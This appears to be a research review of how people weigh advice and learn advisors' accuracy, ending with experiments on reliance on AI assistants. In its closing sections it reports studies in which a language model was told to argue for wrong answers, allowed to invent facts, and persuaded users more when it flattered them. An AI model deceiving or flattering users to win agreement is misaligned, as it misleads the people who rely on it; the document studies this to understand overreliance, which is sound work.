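Discounting shrinks or disappears when the task is hard. In experiments by Gino and Moore that Løhre and Halkjelsvik summarise, judges weighted advice at 0.41 and 0.39 on easy tasks but 0.52 and 0.54 on difficult ones. Wang and Du (2018), in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, had people estimate how many coins a photographed glass held. The average weight was 0.36 for clear photographs and 0.45 for blurred ones, and people who saw the blurred ones were less confident in their own estimates.

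These results are weaker evidence of overweighting than they may seem, because a blurred photograph makes the question harder for the advisor too. If the blur impairs the judge and the advisor equally, the optimal weight on the advice is still one half, and 0.52 or 0.54 is almost exactly right. Difficulty causes overweighting only if the judge forgets that the advisor faces it too, or if the advisor is actually worse than the judge.

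A clearer test is to give people advice that deserves no weight. *On the inability to ignore useless advice* (Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2017) reports four experiments in which judges moved toward advice they had been told was useless. The effect remained after the researchers controlled for how much judges had meant to use the advice, so politeness or deliberate hedging is unlikely to explain all of it. Schultze (2010) had already reported, in *Die Übernutzung nicht valider Ratschläge*, that judges could not fully discount useless advice.

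Hütter and Fiedler (2019), in *Advice taking under uncertainty*, presented the same information either as advice or as an arbitrary number. People gave less weight to numbers presented as arbitrary, but those numbers still shifted their final judgments.

So people can discount advice on average and still be unable to ignore bad advice. A warning label may well reduce the weight users give to a poor answer, but these experiments suggest that it will still have some influence once they have seen it.

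### Why people discount advice

Yaniv argues that judges discount advice because they know the reasons behind their own estimate but not the reasons behind the advisor's. This fits his finding that knowledgeable people, who can presumably think of more reasons, discount advice more. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018) tested this explanation in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* by misleading people about which answer was theirs.

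Their participants estimated life expectancy in eight countries. They then saw each answer again beside one supposedly from another participant, and could revise their own. On one question in the first experiment, the researchers presented a made-up number as the participant's earlier answer and the participant's real answer as the advice. Anyone relying on remembered reasons should have favoured the advice, giving it a weight above 0.5. The 76 participants who didn't report noticing the switch gave it 0.39, favouring the made-up number because they believed it was theirs.

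That weight was still higher than the 0.23 participants gave to advice on ordinary questions. Trouche and colleagues suspect that participants gave the switched advice more weight because the number was familiar, as they had given it themselves a few minutes earlier. When the researchers made the two numbers equally familiar in the next two experiments, the weight on switched advice was 0.26 and 0.29, compared with 0.20 and 0.17 on ordinary questions. Some of the remaining difference could come from participants remembering their reasons, so the access explanation may be partly right.

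People might also invent reasons for whatever they take to be their own view. To test this, participants in a fourth experiment had to answer as quickly as possible, and the weight on advice stayed low, at 0.22. But they still took 5.4 seconds on average, which is long enough to think of a reason and only about a second less than people took under no time pressure.

According to the anchoring explanation, judges start from their own number and stop adjusting too soon. Wang and Du object that insufficient adjustment doesn't explain why many people don't move at all while others adopt the advice completely. They also cite studies in which people discounted advice that arrived before the question. This second objection is hard to reconcile with Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's calorie experiments, in which people used others' opinions better when they hadn't formed an estimate first. Röseler, Incerti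 and colleagues, in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, found no evidence for such one-directional adjustment in anchoring generally. Treffenstädt (2017), in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, concludes that studies comparing the explanations favour the two other older ones, access to reasons and an inflated view of one's own opinion.

Anchoring is more convincing as an explanation of why useless advice moves people. The judge anchors on the advisor's number, which pulls their estimate toward the advice. The judge could also anchor on their own number in the same judgment, and the two effects would partly cancel out.

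Overconfidence clearly plays some part. In Wang and Du's first study, more confident people gave advice less weight, and people who trusted the advice more gave it more weight. Together, the two ratings accounted for about half of the variation between people in the weight they gave advice. However, participants rated their trust after revising their estimates, so those who had ignored the advice may have reported low trust to match. The paper also describes participants as very confident, but their average confidence rating was 3.43 on a scale from 0 to 6, only slightly above the midpoint.

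Overconfidence can't account for all of people's discounting of advice. Trouche and colleagues describe work in which Soll and Mannes measured judges' opinions of themselves and of their advisors. Judges overrated themselves, but they discounted advice by more than those inflated ratings could explain. Zonca and colleagues likewise found discounting even when people had full information about accuracy.

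A fourth possibility is that discounting is sensible caution. Trouche and colleagues propose that people evolved to be wary of what others tell them, because other people's interests seldom match their own. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a thesis chapter by Jaquiery, tested whether suspicion lowers the weight people give to advice. A computer generated advice about historical dates in the same way for two advisors. Participants learned that one advisor would always try to help and that the other might sometimes mislead them. Even when they rated a piece of advice as honest, they gave it a weight of 0.67 if it came from the first advisor and 0.48 if it came from the second.

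Only 15 people contributed to that comparison, though an earlier run of the same design gave the same result. The comparison shows that suspicion reduces the use of advice, but not that it does so in ordinary experiments, where the advisor is an anonymous student with no motive to deceive. Participants also discounted honest advice. Their first answers were off by about 19 years on average and the advice by about 8, which would justify giving the advice a weight of roughly 0.85.

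Løhre and Halkjelsvik studied advice-taking outside the laboratory, using five seasons of a Norwegian game show in which contestants estimated quantities such as how far a cow walks in 24 hours. Contestants could ask friends or family, celebrities, or the average viewer from their home town. By the final round, the average prize at stake was about a month's salary. Across 49 contestants, the average weight of advice was 0.58. They adopted the advice completely 22 percent of the time and rejected it completely 12 percent of the time, roughly the reverse of the usual laboratory pattern.

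High stakes don't clearly explain the weight contestants gave to advice. They saved most of their advice for the later, more valuable rounds, but in the final round the weight they gave it had no relation to the size of the prize. The show also differed from the laboratory in other ways that matter for the rival explanations. Advisors could give their reasons, friends had little cause to mislead, and hardly anyone could claim expertise on the questions. Contestants were also on television, where ignoring a friend's help might look rude.

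Contestants stated their own estimates first, as laboratory judges do, so discounting should have appeared here if anchoring on one's own estimate were enough to cause it. They gave the home-town average, a number with no reasons attached, a weight of 0.61, compared with 0.53 for friends and family. That difference could be chance, and an average of many people deserves more weight anyway, but it does not support the access explanation.

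No single explanation covers the results of these experiments, but together they suggest that people give extra weight to whatever they regard as their own answer. People also seem to give advice more or less weight depending on their confidence and their view of the advisor.

The contestants also gained nothing from giving advice more weight. Their average error was 22 percent of the answer scale, and it would have been the same if they had always ignored the advice or always adopted it. Always averaging their own estimate with the advisor's would have reduced it only to 21 percent. Contestant and advisor erred in the same direction about 80 percent of the time, so combining their estimates cancelled very little error.

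### From one round to many

A single-round experiment can show how a description, a harder question or a suspicion changes the weight people give an advisor they don't yet know. With repeated use, people can judge the advisor by its record instead of its description, and a user who first gave an assistant's advice a weight of 0.3 may end up giving it any weight. Yaniv's experiments couldn't have detected this change, because the advice on each question came from a different student.

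A researcher also cannot tell from one answer whether a person relies on advice selectively. A judge who keeps their own estimate once may have spotted a mistake in the advice or may be stubborn. Telling these apart requires many answers from the same person, with advice that is sometimes better and sometimes worse.

Repeated advice can also change the judge's own estimates. In their 2025 experiments on learning, Schultze and colleagues asked students to estimate distances between European capitals. Students who received no advice were off by an average of about 70 percent of the true distance. Those who received advice were off by about 47 percent on their first estimates, before they saw the advice for that question, and 43 percent on their final ones. Revising toward the advice accounted for only about 5 points of the 28-point reduction in error. The rest came from earlier advice, which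 had probably given them a better sense of the right scale.

In a second experiment, students guessed the weights of household objects. Those with a good or middling advisor made much better first estimates than those with no advisor. Those with a very poor advisor did slightly worse than those with none, though that difference could be due to chance.

The weight of advice does not measure any influence the advisor had on the judge's first estimate, because it starts from that estimate. A judge who has learned a great deal from an advisor may already be close to the advisor's answer before seeing it, and so revise only a little. A researcher who looked only at that revision would conclude that the advisor hardly affects the judge.

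## Experiments in which people learn an advisor's accuracy

Experimenters usually fix each advisor's accuracy, show judges dozens of its answers, and check whether judges come to follow the more accurate advisors more. Judges do learn which advisors are more accurate, sometimes within about twenty questions, but they adjust their decisions much less than they should. If nobody shows them the right answers, they partly mistake an advisor's agreement with their own answers for accuracy.

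### How reputations form

In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) ran four studies of how people use advice and form opinions of advisors. Three measured how much weight participants gave to advice, and the fourth measured how much they would pay for it. Participants formed opinions of their advisors quickly and revised them unevenly, so an advisor may lose a good reputation more easily than gain one. Yaniv and Kleinberger relate this to the negativity effect, the tendency to give bad information about a person more weight than good information.

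Judges discounted advice even from advisors with a good reputation. In Yaniv's later summary of the results, judges noticed whether advice was good or poor but discounted both kinds.

Judges can tell good advisors from poor ones even without outcome feedback, and Jaquiery and Yeung cite Yaniv and Kleinberger's work as evidence. Yaniv and Kleinberger explain that judges discount advice because they know their own reasons but not the advisor's. This suggests that judges can assess an advisor by checking the advice against what they know, and they may come to distrust one whose answers are often far from their own. This works well when the judge knows the subject, but a judge who doesn't may distrust a good advisor.

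### Trust based on agreement

Pescetelli and Yeung proposed that people without feedback treat an advisor's agreement as a sign of accuracy, and give it more weight when they feel sure of their own answer. They tested this in three experiments that used the task from Jaquiery's dots experiment. Participants were right about 70 percent of the time. Roughly half of them heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong. The rest learned only their overall score after each block of trials, so they couldn't use it to work out which advisor was better.

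The first experiment had 46 participants and four simulated advisors, two right 80 percent of the time and two 60 percent. In each pair, one advisor said "I'm sure" only when it was right, while the other's confidence had no relation to its accuracy. Over about 100 trials with each advisor, participants rated the accurate advisors as more competent and followed them more. They also preferred the advisors whose confidence was informative. Pescetelli and Yeung found no reliable difference between people with and without feedback, but with only 23 people in each group they could easily have missed one. In the group without feedback, accuracy clearly affected how much people followed an advisor, but its effect on ratings fell just short of significance.

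This learning was possible but slow. By the agreement formula, a judge who is right 70 percent of the time agrees with the better advisors on 62 percent of trials and with the worse ones on 54 percent. Even if a participant had counted agreements perfectly over 100 trials with one advisor of each kind, the worse advisor would have agreed more often by chance about one time in eight.

The second experiment separated agreement from accuracy. Pescetelli and Yeung programmed some advisors to repeat many of the participant's mistakes, so an advisor with 60 percent accuracy could agree with the participant 80 percent of the time. Other advisors disagreed more often but were right 80 percent of the time. Without feedback, participants rated the agreeing advisors as more competent, and accuracy had no detectable effect on the ratings. Accuracy did have a small effect on how far participants followed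 the advice, so they may have learned slightly more than they could report. With feedback, accuracy mattered most, but participants still rated advisors who agreed more often higher than equally accurate advisors who agreed less.

In the third experiment, all three advisors were right 70 percent of the time and agreed with the participant equally often overall. On trials where the participant was right, one advisor agreed more often if the participant was sure, another agreed more often if the participant was unsure, and the third agreed equally often in both cases. Participants without feedback gave their highest ratings to the advisor who agreed more often when they were sure. Those with feedback gave theirs to the advisor who agreed more often when they were unsure, whose agreement gave them information they didn't already have.

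The evidence that people weigh agreement by their own confidence is only moderate. The theory predicted that, without feedback, participants would put the least trust in the advisor who agreed with them when they were unsure, but they did not. The result is still worrying for anyone whose AI assistant adapts to what they seem to believe. Such an assistant would agree most readily when the user sounds certain, and participants who could not check the answers put the most trust in the advisor who agreed with them in that way.

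### Choosing between accurate and agreeable advisors

Outside the laboratory, people also choose whom to ask for advice. Jaquiery and Yeung studied this choice in nine online experiments with 360 participants, after exclusions. Each participant worked with two simulated advisors in turn, then chose between them on every question. Some participants did the dots task without feedback. The others answered questions about the dates of twentieth-century events, and some of them received feedback while they were getting to know the advisors. The table gives the average share of choices that went to the advisor named first.

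| Advisors on offer | Dots, no feedback | Dates, no feedback | Dates, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate or less accurate | 57% | 45% | 67% |
| More agreeing or less agreeing | 61% | 63% | 52% |
| Accurate or agreeing | 54% | 49% | 83% |

Without feedback, participants doing the dots task slightly preferred the more accurate advisor, but those answering questions about dates did not. The dates group saw 15 answers from each advisor and were right 59 percent of the time, so the advisors' expected rates of agreement with them differed by only about 4 percentage points. Even someone who counted agreements perfectly would have identified the better advisor only slightly more often than chance.

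Feedback made the same two advisors much easier to tell apart, though participants didn't use it perfectly. One was right about 80 percent of the time and the other about 59 percent. Someone who kept exact score over 15 questions with each advisor, and then always chose the one with the higher score, would have chosen the more accurate advisor about 90 percent of the time. Participants did so 67 percent of the time.

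The last row of the table shows the largest effect of feedback. In the dates version, the accurate advisor's answers were typically about 4 years from the truth, while the agreeing advisor's were about 4 years from the participant's own estimate and 16 from the truth. Advice from the accurate advisor reduced participants' average error by nearly 10 years, compared with about 1.5 years for the agreeing advisor. With feedback, participants strongly preferred the accurate advisor after only 10 to 15 questions with each, but without it they chose the agreeing advisor about half the time.

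That even split averages over people who chose very differently. Some always chose the accurate advisor, some always chose the agreeing one, and the rest fell in between. Jaquiery and Yeung suggest that some people may really prefer agreement and others accuracy, but they can't rule out that participants who saw no difference just picked a favourite. It is also uncertain whether feedback removes the preference for agreement. The drop from 63 to 52 percent was not statistically significant, and in Pescetelli and Yeung's second experiment, agreement still increased trust among people who had feedback on every trial.

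Small preferences like these could matter more when people keep choosing their own sources. Pescetelli and Yeung simulated two groups of decision-makers with opposite biases, who learned whom to trust from agreement and confidence. Both groups kept their biases when they chose advisors by trust and rarely saw correct answers, but the biases faded when they often saw correct answers or chose advisors at random. Jaquiery (2021), in *Exploring Social Metacognition*, ran similar simulations with preferences as varied as those of real participants, and found that this variety made echo chambers form more slowly and limited how far opinions polarised.

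### Knowing how good an advisor is and using it

People with good feedback might still follow a good advisor too little, either because they don't realise how good it is or because they don't act on what they know. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, distinguished between these explanations. Their 89 participants watched a cloud of dots for half a second and judged the direction in which some of them were moving together. Participants also estimated the probability that they were right, meaning within 10 degrees of the true direction. They then saw an artificial advisor's answer and confidence, gave a final answer, and saw the true direction.

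Each participant worked with seven advisors for 54 trials each. The program built the advisors from the participant's own earlier results, usually changing one trait at a time:

- One advisor matched the participant in every respect.
- Two were 20 percentage points more or less accurate.
- Two were 20 points more or less confident on average, but no more or less accurate.
- Two had the participant's average accuracy and confidence, but one was much surer when it was right, and the other's confidence had no relation to its accuracy.

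Zonca and colleagues calculated the optimal weight on each trial with a Bayesian model, which starts with an estimate of how likely each possibility is and updates it as evidence arrives. The model had only the information available to the participant. It initially assigned equal probability to every level of skill a new advisor might have. On each trial, it combined the participant's and advisor's answers, confidence ratings and records so far to find the most probable direction. It then used the true direction to update its estimates of the advisor's accuracy, average confidence and ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

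In the first experiment, which had 46 participants, advice raised average accuracy from 42 to 51 percent. With the most accurate advisor, participants' accuracy rose by 16 percentage points, while the model's would have risen by about 28. Zonca and colleagues report that, across all conditions, participants left an average of 13 percent of accuracy gains unrealised, with a range of 2 to 28 percent, but they don't explain what that percentage is a share of. The differences in accuracy between participants and the model are easier to interpret, and ranged from 0 to 12 percentage points depending on the advisor.

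Two errors account for most of this loss. First, participants gave too much weight to their own answers and confidence. Their average weight of advice was 0.36, although the advisors were on average as accurate as they were. Second, they neglected the advisor's confidence on individual trials. Compared with the model, they underused the advisor's confidence about seven times as much as they underused their own.

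The second error is that participants failed to apply what they knew about an advisor in general to the trial in front of them. They followed more accurate advisors more, but adjusted about a third as much as the model did. The weights below are approximate values implied by the first experiment's fitted results. The last column gives the measured difference in accuracy between participants and the model.

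| Advisor's accuracy relative to the participant's | Participants' weight | Model's weight | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points lower | 0.31 | 0.36 | 1 point |
| Equal | 0.37 | 0.53 | 4 points |
| 20 points higher | 0.43 | 0.70 | 12 points |

The table shows why participants lost most with the best advisor. They habitually discounted advice and adjusted too little to the advisor's accuracy. With the best advisor, both errors make the weight on advice too low, and the loss grows with the square of the shortfall. With a poor advisor, the errors nearly cancel out, so the weight is about right.

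Participants responded to an advisor's general level of confidence, which they should largely have ignored. An advisor who was habitually 20 points more confident than the participant gained about as much extra weight as one who was 20 points more accurate. This may be the study's most troubling result for users of chatbots that sound sure of nearly everything.

### Why the true figures didn't help

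After working with each advisor in the first experiment, participants estimated its accuracy and their own. They correctly ranked the most accurate advisor above themselves, but estimated its advantage at only about 10 points when it was actually 20. They also failed to notice which advisor's confidence was informative. These misjudgments could have explained some of the loss.

The second experiment tested this with 43 new participants. Before they met each advisor, a screen showed its accuracy, its average confidence and how well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, along with the same figures for the participant. Participants still saw the true direction after every trial. Their average weight of advice was 0.35, almost the same as before, and their weights were no closer to the model's overall. The loss with the most accurate advisor was 10 points, down from 12. Participants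 used differences in confidence on individual trials a little better, and the study was too small to rule out a slight overall improvement.

Zonca and colleagues conclude that people have trouble combining the information. Participants can learn from the figures that an advisor is better on average, but not how far to move when the two answers are 40 degrees apart, the advisor is 80 percent sure and they are 60 percent sure. They have to work that out on every trial, and the researchers think people simplify the problem by always giving the advice close to a middling weight. The researchers taught participants how to read the figures but not how to use them, so teaching a simple rule for using advice might have worked better.

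Mental effort is not the whole explanation. Participants ended up 6 points less accurate than the best advisor in the first experiment and 4 points less accurate in the second. They could have done better without any calculation by copying that advisor's answers, and in the second experiment the screen had shown them that the advisor was more accurate than they were.

Telling participants their own record reduced their overconfidence somewhat but did not noticeably improve their reliance on advice. In the first experiment, their confidence in their initial answers averaged 69 percent, but they were right only 46 percent of the time. In the second, the figures were 63 and 47 percent.

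Some people also benefited from advice much more than others. The third of participants whose weights were closest to the model's gained 13 points of accuracy on average. The third whose weights were furthest from the model's gained 0 to 2 points with most advisors and lost 4 points with the least accurate advisor. People tended to use advice worse if they were overconfident or if their confidence was a poor guide to when they were right. These people also tended to be less accurate before advice, so advice often helped the people with the most room to improve the least.

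### Distrust after an error

If a good reputation is easier to lose than to gain, one bad answer from an AI assistant might permanently discourage a user from relying on it. However, even a perfectly rational judge would react more strongly to errors than to successes from an advisor who is usually right. Suppose a judge thinks an advisor is either excellent (right 95 percent of the time) or mediocre (right 70 percent of the time). A right answer multiplies the odds that the advisor is excellent by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36. A wrong answer divides them by 0.30/0.05, or 6, so it takes about six right answers to make up for one wrong one.

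By this reasoning, trust should recover if the user keeps asking and finds the later answers correct. Someone who checks one answer a day would regain the original level of trust in about a week. People may well lose more trust after an error than this calculation warrants, but showing that would require comparing their reactions with the calculation.

Distrust is more likely to last if users stop asking for advice, because they then never see the answers that would change their minds. Most of these experiments couldn't show this, since participants received advice on every trial whether they wanted it or not. Jaquiery and Yeung's participants could choose between two advisors, but they couldn't decline advice.

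The timing of an error probably matters too. *First Impressions Matter*, an experiment on online financial advice, found that people more often followed advisers who gave good advice before bad than those who gave bad advice first. A rational judge who believed that an adviser's quality was fixed would consider only the overall record. Advisers who started well kept some of their advantage after later giving bad advice, which complicates the idea that good reputations are fragile. Users may therefore abandon an AI assistant over a mistake in its first week that they would have forgiven after a good month. They may also react too little if an assistant that started well gets worse.

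Even a badly damaged reputation may change reliance only modestly. In Zonca and colleagues' first experiment, the weight participants gave to advice differed by only about 0.12 between an advisor 20 points better than they were and one 20 points worse. But even the best advisor was wrong about a third of the time, so no single error would have seemed shocking. Together, these results suggest that people who keep using an assistant and can check its answers are more likely to regain trust in it than to distrust it permanently. None of these experiments followed anyone for weeks after an AI error, so this is an inference from much shorter encounters.

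### Easier conditions than real life

Participants had several advantages over someone learning about an AI assistant at home. Zonca and colleagues told them that each advisor's performance would be stable, and they knew when a new advisor took over. The groups with feedback usually got it within seconds, whereas someone who asks an assistant about a tax return or a damp wall may wait months to learn whether the answer was right, or may never learn. Each experiment also used a single narrow task. The experiments therefore probably overstate how well people learn an AI system's accuracy in daily life.

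These experiments were short, which could matter in either direction. Jaquiery and Yeung's dots experiments took about 39 minutes on average and their dates experiments about 17, while Zonca and colleagues' participants came to the laboratory twice. With months of practice, people might get better at using what they know about an advisor. There is little sign of this so far, since Zonca and colleagues' participants had largely settled into a pattern after about 18 trials with each advisor. However, 54 trials are too few to rule out slow improvement.

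## Experiments on how people weigh AI advice and learn its accuracy

In most of the experiments so far, the advisor supplied only a number or a choice, and participants knew little about it beforehand. A chatbot, by contrast, can argue for its answer, and people already have opinions about machines when they ask their first question. Recent experiments suggest that people give a language model's advice more weight than an ordinary person's from the start, and that they reduce this weight mainly when someone shows them that the model was wrong.

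### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Researchers have long disagreed about whether people trust algorithms too little or too readily. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) found what they called algorithm aversion, in which people abandoned an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it forecast better than the human alternative. Logg and colleagues (2019) reported what looked like the opposite, algorithm appreciation. Their participants gave advice more weight if they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from people.

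The two research groups measured different things. Dietvorst's participants chose whether their pay would depend on an algorithm's forecasts or on a person's, often their own, and some had first seen the algorithm make inaccurate forecasts. Logg's participants made an estimate, saw a number that supposedly came from an algorithm or from other people, and revised their estimate, usually without finding out how accurate the advice was.

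The same person could produce both results. Suppose a judge gives people's advice a weight of 0.35 and an algorithm's advice 0.45. In Logg's design, this judge appreciates algorithms. In Dietvorst's design, the same judge has to pick either the algorithm's forecast or their own. They will pick their own, which looks like aversion, because they still think it deserves more than half the weight.

*Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* (Leffrang, Bösch and Müller, 2023) describes other conditions that affect how people respond to algorithms. People accept algorithms more readily for objective tasks, for instance, and Logg's effect shrank when participants were experts or compared the algorithm with their own estimates. The paper also reports an experiment in which participants saw an advisor make an error and the researchers measured how much weight they gave its advice. The 87 participants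 played the manager of a flood-protection organisation and forecast a river's level ten times. Each time they saw a forecast attributed to either an algorithm or a human expert, revised their own, and learned the true level. Both groups saw identical forecasts. The first was so bad that following it cost 30 percent of the starting money, and the other nine were good.

Leffrang and colleagues found no sign that one bad error made participants discount the algorithm's advice more than the expert's. Over the later rounds, participants increased their use of the algorithm's advice faster than the expert's. This is weak evidence against Dietvorst's result, because the sample was small and participants couldn't abandon the advisor. The screen also showed the advisor's average error over the previous 34 periods, which may have helped people see the bad first forecast as a fluke.

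### How much weight language models get

Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, compared advice from a language model with advice from people. Students in Osaka read 30 Japanese news articles, some written wholly or partly by an older language model, and estimated what percentage of each text a human had written. They then saw an estimate from GPT-4 or from another student, and answered again. They learned their results only at the end. In 2025 the researchers repeated the experiment with new students and added advice from linguists. The table shows the average weight students gave to each kind of advice.

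| Experiment | Weight on algorithm or AI | Weight on people |
|---|---|---|
| Leffrang and colleagues, river levels | 0.40 | 0.31 (an expert) |
| Fu and Hanaki, 2023–24 | 0.59 | 0.33 (fellow students) |
| Fu and Hanaki, 2025 | 0.51 | 0.32 (earlier students), 0.55 (linguists) |

The weights participants gave other students are close to the average for a neutrally described advisor in the meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues. They gave GPT-4 considerably more weight, although it was hardly more accurate. In the first experiment, GPT-4 and the student advisors both missed the true percentage by about 28 points on average, and participants' own first answers missed by about 29. Participants should therefore have given each advisor a weight of about one half, so they probably gave GPT-4 slightly too much and other students much too little.

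Fu and Hanaki's results fit this. Advice from GPT-4 reduced the average error by about 3 points, and advice from students reduced it by about 1.5. They attribute the larger improvement to the higher quality of GPT-4's advice. But the average quality of the two sources differed by only 0.2 points, so participants weighting GPT-4's advice better may explain much of the larger improvement.

In 2025, students gave the linguists' advice more weight than any other source's, though the linguists' estimates were off by about 31 points and GPT-4's by about 28. The students had no feedback that would have revealed this, so they presumably relied on how the sources were described. They also gave GPT-4 less weight than students had in 2023 and 2024, even though they used ChatGPT on far more days a week. Familiarity may have made them more cautious, but the comparison can't show that anyone's reliance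 changed, because the students were different and the procedure had changed slightly.

People can give two AI sources together more weight than their own judgement. In some rounds of the forecasting experiment from *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, participants saw one recommendation from an organisation's AI system and another from a personal AI assistant. In these rounds, the 69 participants kept about a third of the weight on their own first forecast and gave about two thirds to the two AI systems combined.

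### Five conversations with a chatbot

The AI in these studies supplied a number, but in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) let it argue and tested whether people learn how reliable it is. Participants first answered 30 questions with two possible answers, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each from 0 to 100. One question was whether a billiard ball or a scale model of the Earth of the same size would be smoother. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an advisor in text conversations of up to five minutes, and answered each one again.

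The advisor was usually a language model. The researchers told it which answer to defend and allowed it to invent facts. In the first four conversations, it defended the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth conversation, it always argued against the participant's own answer, and the researchers recorded how often the participant switched answers.

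In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after every conversation, while the 128 students in the second never did. In both, the last conversation was about a question on which the student had been very unsure. The third experiment, with 420 students, assigned feedback at random and made it harder for the advisor to persuade the student in the last conversation. That conversation was about the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the advisor always had to argue for a wrong answer. Some of these students had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint from "the LLM Assistant" that gave an answer without reasons.

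The table shows how often participants switched to the advisor's answer on the last question.

| Last question | Feedback | Advisor always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure, conversation | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure, conversation | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Sure and correct, conversation | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| Sure and correct, conversation | No | 38% | – | 48% |
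| Sure and correct, hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| Sure and correct, hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |

With feedback, people followed the advisor with the good record much more than the one with the bad record. Without feedback, the record made no detectable difference. People followed the advisor with the bad record more often, 48 percent compared with 38 percent, but that gap is small enough to be chance.

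People did not learn perfectly from feedback. In the first experiment, 61 percent of students switched to the answer of an assistant that had just been wrong four times out of four. They had good reason to ignore it, since an assistant that guessed at random would be wrong four times in a row only once in 16 tries. However, these students were themselves close to guessing. Jones and colleagues estimate from their confidence ratings that about 40 percent would have switched by chance, so the assistant's arguments account for roughly 20 percentage points.

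In 67 percent of cases, students who received feedback gave up a correct answer they had been sure of, but it was reasonable for them to defer. Across the experiments, 45 percent of the answers that participants gave with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong. The assistant had also just corrected two of each student's confident mistakes when it argued for a falsehood for the first time. Students without feedback, who had no such grounds for relying on the assistant, gave up their correct answer only 38 percent of the time. People who use a very good assistant will be in much the same position as the students with feedback when it makes its first serious mistake, and their well-founded reliance will make them more likely to accept the mistake.

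The hints help separate the effect of a good record from the effect of good arguments. Overall, conversations persuaded people 42 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for hints. But with feedback, a good record multiplied the odds of switching by about eight for conversations and five for hints, a difference that could be due to chance. The simplest explanation is that people learn whether an advisor's answers tend to be right, and that conversation adds a separate persuasive effect. A secondary measure, the change in confidence, suggested that a good record matters more in conversation, but this result barely reached significance.

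### Trust that starts high

The fourth experiment compared AI with human advisors. The decisions were made by 263 adults recruited online, all of whom received feedback. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-5 instead of the GPT-4.5 used in the earlier experiments. The human advisors were other participants, who also had to defend whichever answer the researchers assigned. Across all five conversations, people's final answers matched the AI's 83 percent of the time and the human advisor's 65 percent of the time.

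In the first conversation, before the AI had any track record, 83 percent of people switched to its answer when it disagreed with them, compared with 50 percent for a human advisor. After four conversations in which the AI had been right every time, 90 percent switched, a rise that could be due to chance. After four in which it had been wrong half the time, 55 percent did. Jones and colleagues conclude that people started with high trust in the AI and lost it when they saw errors, rather than building it up as they saw successes. In the second experiment, where students never saw the correct answers, their willingness to switch did not change systematically.

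A good record probably earns an advisor a little extra trust. The comparison between 83 and 90 percent is slightly unfair, because the AI mostly defended true answers in the first conversation but defended false ones half the time in the last. A fairer comparison, which the researchers had not planned, shows a rise from 74 to 90 percent. In the first experiment, the rate of switching to the always-right assistant rose from 80 to 95 percent over the first four conversations. But when people already follow an advisor 75 or 80 percent of the time, their trust can fall much further than it can rise.

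By contrast, people usually discount advice from humans until they have a reason not to. In the fourth experiment, a good record hardly helped the human advisors. On the last question, people switched to the advisor's answer 51 percent of the time if the advisor had always been right, and 45 percent if the advisor had been right half the time. They estimated that the always-right advisors had made fewer errors, but they didn't rate them as more reliable.

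The human advisors may have done poorly for reasons other than being human. They were strangers with no special knowledge, and about half the time they had to argue against their own answer. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. Even when defending a true answer, they made false statements in 35 percent of conversations, compared with 5 percent for the AI. Nobody told the participants which kind of advisor they had, but 94 percent of those who talked to the AI recognised it, so the experiment can't show how much of the AI's advantage came from its arguments and how much from people's opinion of AI. A doctor or a knowledgeable friend might do much better than these advisors.

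### Why people did not learn without feedback

Jones and colleagues had predicted that people would learn something about the assistant even without feedback, as participants had in the experiments of Yaniv and Kleinberger and of Pescetelli and Yeung. One likely reason the students didn't is that they couldn't infer the assistant's accuracy from how often it agreed with them. Each student had answered two of the four introductory questions correctly. An always-right assistant agreed with the two right answers and an always-wrong assistant with the two wrong ones, so both agreed twice. In the agreement formula, the advisor's accuracy has no effect on the agreement rate when the judge is right half the time, as each student was here.

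Even if the researchers had not deliberately balanced the questions, students could have learned almost nothing about the assistant's accuracy from whether it agreed with them. In the first two experiments, students answered only 49 percent of the 30 questions correctly, about as many as they would have by guessing. Their most confident answers were right 55 percent of the time. On questions they answered that confidently, an assistant that was always right would agree with them 55 percent of the time, and one that was always wrong would agree 45 percent of the time. Students would need about 100 such questions to tell the two apart.

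The form of the answers also affected how easily people could recognize a bad advisor. Yaniv and Kleinberger's advisors gave dates, and an advisor that dates the American constitution to 1450 is obviously unreliable. When a question has only two possible answers, neither looks absurd. A chatbot can also make a strange answer sound sensible by explaining it.

Even so, the arguments contained some information, and people responded to it. In the first conversation of the first two experiments, students who disagreed with the assistant switched 84 percent of the time when it defended a true answer and 57 percent when it defended a false one. In a combined analysis of all four experiments, this advantage for true answers rose with people's confidence, from about 1 percentage point at a confidence of 50 to about 17 points at 90. Bare hints gave true answers no advantage, so people seem to have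 noticed weaknesses in the reasoning and not merely in the answer.

But noticing a bad argument did not make students warier of the assistant on the next question. In the second experiment, they rated the always-wrong assistant as making more errors than the always-right one (4.0 compared with 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but switched to its answer just as often. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be sure enough of an answer to keep it, but not sure enough to conclude that the advisor is unreliable until someone confirms the answer. Students in the second experiment may also have switched because even a doubtful assistant seemed better than their own guess. That can't explain the third experiment, in which nearly half of the students without feedback switched from an answer they were sure of to the one an always-wrong assistant gave.

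People who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were slightly more accurate but no harder to persuade. Those who said they enjoy effortful thinking were a little harder to persuade. The assistant was also more likely to persuade participants if it flattered them in its opening message. Flattery may work, or the assistant may have flattered people who already seemed likely to agree, though the link remained after the researchers accounted for how the participant had opened the conversation.

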